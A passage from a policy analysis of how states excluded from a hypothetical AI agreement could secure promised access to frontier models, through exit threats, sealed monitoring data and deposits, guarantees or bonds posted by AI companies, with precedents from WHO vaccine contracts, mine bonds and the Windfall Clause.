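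Other measures put the open models further back. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. That may be because developers prepare their models for the public tests. The size of the gap matters to a state deciding whether to leave. By the earlier estimate from the Remote Labor Index, a model three months behind would complete at least half as many freelance projects as the newest one. A model nine months behind would complete about 14 percent as many if scores grow by a constant percentage each month, or 35 percent if they rise by a constant number of points.

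These models make the threat to leave more believable as a delay goes on, because they may overtake the model the leading state promised.

But China would probably be one of the leading states in a serious AI agreement. If it signed, it too would have to keep to the limits, and could no longer release ever more capable models to everyone. The leavers would still have the models they had downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. The alternative would be strongest if the United States was late and China was not, because China would gain from welcoming the states that the United States had let down. If both were late, the leavers would have almost no other state to turn to.

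### Whether the leading states would miss them

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier, argues that a ban on superintelligence can work without worldwide membership. Its coalition would include the United States, China and the states that control key steps in making chips. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or chipmaking machines, or rent computing power from the coalition for forbidden work, and the chips they already had would wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere.

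On this argument, a leading state would lose very little if six small countries left. The draft also penalizes leaving. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol without repercussions, but a state leaving MIRI's agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and finally seize or disable its hardware. In the example with ten states, these measures could easily turn the $50 million gain from a successful joint exit into a loss.

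The team acknowledges that countries outside the coalition would be expensive to monitor and could attract researchers or host secret projects for members. Research in those countries might also reduce the number of chips that dangerous training needs. The team therefore wants membership at least as wide as the NPT's, and considers it vital to include every country with very large numbers of advanced chips.

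A mass exit would still hurt the agreement, but which states leave matters more than how many. Two countries with large data centers and many AI researchers could do more harm by leaving than 60 without them. A leading state would know this and offer those two a separate deal first. The UAE got wide access to American chips in 2026 through a deal of its own, and it now has little reason to join a protest by poorer states.

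The more a leading state fears that the leavers will train a catastrophic model, the more their exit hurts it, but the more willing it will be to use force against them. Excluded states would be safer threatening something milder, such as buying chips outside the agreement's controls to run existing models. They could also negotiate an exception to the terms for leavers. States that left because of late access, certified by the registrar, could keep their chips as long as inspectors could check that they were not training new models.

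### Steps short of leaving

Excluded states could start with a smaller step than leaving. The easiest is to withhold payments, but that would probably achieve little. Under MIRI's draft, they would have nothing to withhold, because they do not pay for the regular budget. If they had agreed to cover the $0.32 billion annual cost of locking up a $16 billion deposit, stopping would cost the leading state $80 million a quarter, less than a tenth of what it gains from delay.

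Suspending inspections would put more pressure on a leading state, because it could no longer be sure that the limits were holding. Suspension is also easy to reverse, but a leading state might suspect secret training, and inspectors could not go back and check what happened while they were away. Iran tried to preserve a record for that purpose in February 2021. It stopped giving international inspectors the recordings from some of their cameras, but kept the recordings and offered to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The sanctions stayed, and in June 2022 Iran removed many of the cameras.

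Excluded states could improve on Iran's method by continuing to send their monitoring data to the registrar, which would keep the data sealed until access began. For a while, the leading states would not know whether the excluded states were keeping to the limits, but the excluded states could later prove that they had. The registrar would need permission to open the data early if it found signs of a dangerous training run.

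If eight states take a small step together, such as suspending inspections on the same day, each also learns that seven others are willing to act before any of them has risked leaving. State A learns which states it would need to buy off, so the next step should follow soon, perhaps within a month, to leave it little time to make them separate offers.

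## Taking security from AI companies instead of states

An AI company is in some ways easier to hold to a promise than the government of a leading state. It has the model and can switch on access itself. It usually owns offices, equipment and bank accounts in several countries, and it lacks the immunity that protects much state property from foreign courts. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which commits them to enforce arbitration awards made abroad. Excluded states could therefore sign a contract with the company, take security from it and collect an award in any of these countries where it has assets. The leading state would still owe the access, as in the earlier draft clause, and the company's promise would be additional.

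But a company often has less reason to delay access than its government does, because it may lose foreign sales during the delay. The company's deposit gives it a reason to hurry, but deters the government only to the extent that the government cares about the company's losses.

### Five kinds of security

The simplest security is cash, held in an escrow account like the one described earlier. This would cost a company more than it costs a state. If the company borrows at 7 percent and the account earns 2 percent, a $4 billion deposit costs $200 million a year.

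With a bank guarantee, the bank promises to pay a fixed sum when the excluded states present a specified document, such as the registrar's certificate of delay. It pays without asking whether the company was at fault, then recovers the money from the company. At a fee of 1 percent, a $4 billion guarantee costs $40 million a year, though the bank may also demand collateral. A surety bond usually comes from an insurer, and payment is slower because the insurer can first investigate the claim and raise the company's defenses.

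A company could also pledge its own shares, which a trustee would sell if access is late. Or it could issue prepaid credits for its services, which excluded states could use if access is late.

| Security | Who pays first | Who bears the final loss | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The holder, with the company's money | The company | The cash remains if the law keeps it from other creditors |
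| Bank guarantee | The bank | The company, or the bank if the company cannot repay it | The bank still owes the money |
| Surety bond | The insurer, after checking the claim | The company, or the insurer if the company cannot repay it | The insurer still owes the money |
| Pledged shares | Whoever buys the shares | The company's owners, and the excluded states if the price has fallen | The shares are probably worthless |
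| Prepaid credits | The company, in computing time | The company, and the excluded states if they cannot use the credits | The credits are probably worthless |

Shares and credits are weak security against a government ban. An order that stops a company from serving foreigners would probably lower its share price, and it would stop excluded states from using their credits. Credits also cost the company less than their face value. If it spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar of credit, a $1 billion penalty paid in credits costs it only $400 million. Cash and bank guarantees avoid these problems if the holder or bank is outside the leading state.

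### Contracts with vaccine makers

Since 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) has used contracts with companies to secure promised access. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, because companies used such samples to make vaccines that poorer countries struggled to buy. WHO's members responded with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which a company that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network must promise something in return.

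Under WHO's template contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments. These include donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as production proceeds, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to makers in developing countries. A footnote allows the two percentages to range from 5 to 20. Disputes go to binding arbitration, but the template leaves liability, termination, governing law and force majeure (events outside a party's control) for each company to negotiate. It sets no charge for late delivery and requires no deposit.

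Most of the flexible percentages fell. Of the first nine vaccine makers to sign, Novartis promised to donate 10 percent and the other eight promised between 7.5 and 9 percent. Most reserved only about another 2 percent for purchase.

The framework has since grown to more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. They secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, and have paid $350 million so far. The payments show that companies will honor a modest, regular obligation. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether they would also hand over a tenth of their vaccine while their own governments were demanding it.

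### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without its central bargain, an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting products. The Assembly must adopt the annex, which is still under negotiation, before countries can sign the agreement, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks, with a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

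The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex* (2026), which the officials leading the talks produced in March, would make the contracts more demanding. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production, at least half of it as a donation. All parts of the system would start at the same time, so countries would not have to share pathogens through it before the companies had obligations. But the draft sets no penalties for breaches and leaves them to the terms of each contract. WHO's director-general would only have to report alleged breaches to the member states.

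Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* that almost every regional group that spoke when talks resumed in September 2026 wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. Pakistan, speaking for one group, rejected voluntary contributions or goodwill as a substitute. The European Union opposes the contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticized the "transactional approach" behind them. Indonesia answered that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

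Withholding pathogens may be a poor way to get companies to sign. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that it may be impractical to prove which sample or genetic sequence it used. Love, who works for an advocacy group on access to knowledge and medicines, would instead enforce benefit sharing at the point where governments authorize and buy the products. Excluded states could apply this to AI by letting a company sell to their governments and large firms only after it posts security. One small country would have little influence, but a hundred acting together might have a good deal.

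### Mine bonds that were too small

Mining regulators take security from companies in advance. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig. The bond must cover the government's cost of restoring the land if the company fails to do so. The regulator releases the bond in stages as the company restores the land. Many American states have similar rules for metal mines.

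Bonds have sometimes been far too small. In December 1992 the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, a subsidiary of a Canadian company, went bankrupt and left behind water contaminated with cyanide and metals. Colorado held less than $5 million in bonds, and the clean-up has cost well over $150 million. Officials had based the bond mainly on the cost of reshaping and replanting the land, and had not planned for years of water treatment.

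Wyoming made a different mistake by letting Alpha Natural Resources, a large coal company, back $411 million of mine clean-up costs with only its own promise to pay, an arrangement called self-bonding. In May 2015 the state decided Alpha no longer qualified and gave it 90 days to find other security. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, and Wyoming accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15 percent of the total. The state avoided an immediate loss because the mines kept operating and the next owner replaced the self-bonds.

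An AI company's own promise to pay would be just as weak, however rich the company was when it signed. The size of the deposit also needs yearly review, because the amount needed to deter delay depends on how much the leading state gains from it. A $16 billion deposit would deter delays of up to eight quarters if each quarter were worth $1 billion to that state. If faster progress raised that value to $3 billion, the same deposit would deter only delays of less than three quarters. The reviews should take place while the company is healthy, because regulators who ask a struggling company for more security may push it into bankruptcy.

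### Climate pledges and the Windfall Clause

A bank could help judge which companies are likely to keep their word. *Making Climate Pledges Stick*, a post by Perez and Vandenbergh on Oxford University's law blog, proposes this for companies that promise to cut their emissions by a distant date. These companies are unlikely to face a penalty if they fail. Under the proposed "carbon letter of credit", a bank commits at the start to buy carbon credits to cover any shortfall at the end, and the company gives the bank security for the cost. The company could instead build the same commitment into a green bond, which raises money for climate projects.

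Both instruments should cost more for a company that intends to miss its target, because the bank or investors take a larger risk. Excluded states could therefore learn more from the fee than from a cash deposit, since a high fee for guaranteeing an AI company's promised access would suggest that the bank expected delay. However, a bank that held enough of the company's cash to cover the whole guarantee would take little risk and so have little reason to charge unreliable companies more. The bank also could not buy a substitute for a unique model as it can buy carbon credits, so it would have to pay money or buy a competitor's service.

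In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the Windfall Clause, which would have bound AI companies to share money rather than access. Companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In the proposal's example, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's economic output, 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, and a much higher share of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $500 billion in profits would owe $3.8 billion. The proposal relied on the law to enforce the promise and did not require a deposit.

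By 2025 no leading AI company had publicly adopted the clause, although a nonprofit, the Windfall Trust, had taken up related ideas. That year, Clare and colleagues still listed pledges to give away profits above a threshold as an option, but thought companies might resist them. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019, and any excess was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares. American state officials reviewed that change, but other governments had no say in it. If a company owes access to excluded states, its contract should require their consent to any change, as the terms of the escrow account do.

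### When the company's own government forbids delivery

A company that wants to deliver may be unable to. India's Serum Institute was the main early supplier of vaccines to COVAX, but India restricted exports when its own outbreak worsened in spring 2021, and the company did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. If the company had posted security, it would have forfeited it because of the Indian government's decision.

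The same problem arose for AI in 2026, in a form that is harder to prove. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the White House was deciding which organizations could use the latest American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the first users of their cybersecurity models themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said the companies would now need explicit government approval for each partner. The plan also included Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which would reportedly put the White House in charge of approving access.

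A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official called any testing or meetings with government experts "voluntary" and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". President Trump's June executive order also disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the policy, still considers the arrangement equivalent to licensing.

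CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finalized its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access.

Suppose a company delivered late to an excluded state after a private request from the White House, like the one about British testers that Stan described. If the official account is right, the company chose to be late and should pay. If CNBC's sources are right, it had little choice, but it would have no order to show an arbitrator. The contract therefore has to specify in advance who pays when a government intervenes and what counts as proof of the intervention.

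### Excuse the company, make it pay or guarantee the bond

The first possible clause excuses the company if its government forbids delivery. Companies would prefer this, and banks and insurers would probably charge less for guarantees. But the leading state could then delay access without penalty by issuing an order. If excluded states have to accept such a clause, it should require a written, published order that names the service, so that a phone call from an official would not excuse the company.

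The second clause makes the company pay for late delivery regardless of what its government does, so the company would lobby against a ban and excluded states would not have to find out who caused the delay. But the penalty may matter too little to the government if, as in the data center example, it counts each dollar its companies lose as 30 cents.

| Clause | Who finally pays $2.4bn for a late quarter | Average cost to the government, in its own view | Government's result from delay |
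|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse the company | Nobody | $0 | Gains $1.0bn |
| Company pays anyway | The company | $0.36bn | Gains $0.64bn |
| Government guarantees the bond | The government | $1.2bn | Loses $0.2bn |

The averages again assume that judges penalize half of real delays. To deter the government under the second clause, the charge would have to exceed about $6.7 billion a quarter, which would use up a $16 billion deposit in less than two and a half quarters. Companies might refuse to sign on those terms because they could lose billions through a decision they opposed.

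Under the third clause, the government agrees to cover what its own orders cost the company. The excluded states should still collect from the company's deposit first, and the company should then recover the money from its government. This sequence matters because the company can sue at home, where the government may have accepted that courts can order it to pay. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the US Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after a change in the law broke its promises about how they could keep their accounts. The law had changed in 1989, seven years before the ruling, so such a claim can take many years, but the excluded states would already have been paid.

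If the government refused to reimburse the company, the excluded states would be no worse off than under the second clause. So they should ask for the third clause, and treat a refusal to give the guarantee as a warning that the leading state wants to keep the option to block access.

Under the guarantee, a company that was late because it had built too few data centers might ask officials for an order so that taxpayers would pay the penalty. To discourage this, the company could bear the first 10 percent of every charge, and the guarantee could exclude delays that began before the order.

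Companies should also have a duty to supply an older model while the newest one is unavailable, but a general promise to make reasonable efforts may not create that duty. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), American sanctions threatened to delay dollar payments under a shipping contract, and the customer offered euros instead. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner's duty to make reasonable efforts did not require it to accept something different from what the contract promised. An AI contract should therefore name the older model as a substitute.

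### Dividing $16 billion among four companies

Suppose a leading state has four AI companies with combined AI revenue of $200 billion a year, and each posts a share of the $16 billion deposit in proportion to its AI revenue. Later a fifth company, V, enters the market. The sums below are in billions of dollars, and the annual cost again assumes a 5-percentage-point gap between borrowing costs and interest earned.

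| Company | AI revenue | Deposit | Annual cost | Deposit after V enters, if the total stays at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 6.4 | 0.32 | 5.12 |
| X | 60 | 4.8 | 0.24 | 3.84 |
| Y | 40 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Z | 20 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| V | 50 | n/a | n/a | 3.20 |

Together the four companies pay $0.8 billion a year to lock up their cash, compared with $0.32 billion for a state that can borrow more cheaply. Revenue is easy to measure and roughly reflects what each company can afford. According to *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, WHO divides its $28 million a year on a similar basis, taking account of each company's nature and capacity.

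But a company's revenue may not reflect how important its model is. If Z has the best model, holding it back might give the leading state half of its gain from delay, or $0.5 billion a quarter. If half of delays are caught, Z's penalty would have to exceed $1 billion a quarter to deter delay, which would use up its $1.6 billion deposit before the end of the second quarter. If the total deposit were instead split by the value of the access each company owes, Z would have to deposit about $8 billion, or 40 percent of its annual revenue. Its government could guarantee the part that Z cannot afford.

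#### Free riding

If the four companies pooled their deposits and shared losses in proportion to revenue, Z, with a tenth of the combined revenue, would pay only $100 million of a $1 billion penalty for its own delay. Each company's deposit should therefore cover that company's delays. The other companies' deposits could cover what remains unpaid, but those companies would then need to be able to inspect Z's preparations, and they may not want to reveal their own plans to a competitor in return.

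A company can also refuse to join. If Y stayed out, it would save $160 million a year, and the total deposit would fall to $12.8 billion unless the other three made up the difference. Influenza vaccine makers could avoid signing a contract by developing products from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving a sample. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) records a 2019 amendment that extended the duty to sign to some indirect uses of WHO's materials. For AI, the duty should also cover subsidiaries, licensees and anyone who buys a model, and the leading state should make the deposit a condition of permission to train or sell the most capable models.

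WHO sends an annual questionnaire to everyone it knows to be doing influenza research, and to recipients of virus samples, to find companies that ought to contribute. A registrar could send a similar one to AI developers and check their answers against records of large computing contracts.

#### A new entrant

Keeping the total at $16 billion would return $3.2 billion to the first four companies when V enters, although they would owe as much access as before. Keeping the rate at 8 percent of revenue would be better. V would then deposit $4 billion to cover the extra access it owed, and the total would rise to $20 billion.

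Demanding $4 billion immediately could keep a young company out of the market and protect the established ones. V could instead pay over two years, with a bank guarantee covering the unpaid part. If V already has one of the most capable models, it should pay the full amount at once, because the leading state could otherwise put its best work into new companies that had posted little security.

#### Insolvency

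If X failed, its $4.8 billion would be worth most as cash in an account that its other creditors could not reach. In a similar conflict, the 2019 Redwater case, Canada's Supreme Court held that a bankrupt oil company's remaining assets had to go toward cleaning up its wells before its lenders were paid. An AI contract should not depend on a court taking the same view, so the holders' countries should recognize the excluded states' claim when X pays in the money.

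X's deposit could also buy replacement access from W or Y, since several companies may sell models of similar quality. A promise from a single state lacks this advantage, and so does X's promise if its model was unique or the government has banned all the companies from exporting. Whoever buys X's model from the liquidator should have to take over X's promise and post new security before using the model. Otherwise, X's owners could move the model to a new company and leave the debt with the old one.

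Replacement would be hardest in a general collapse of AI companies, when W and Y might be in trouble too. A bank that had guaranteed all four companies could face several claims at once, so no single bank should guarantee more than a small part of the $16 billion.
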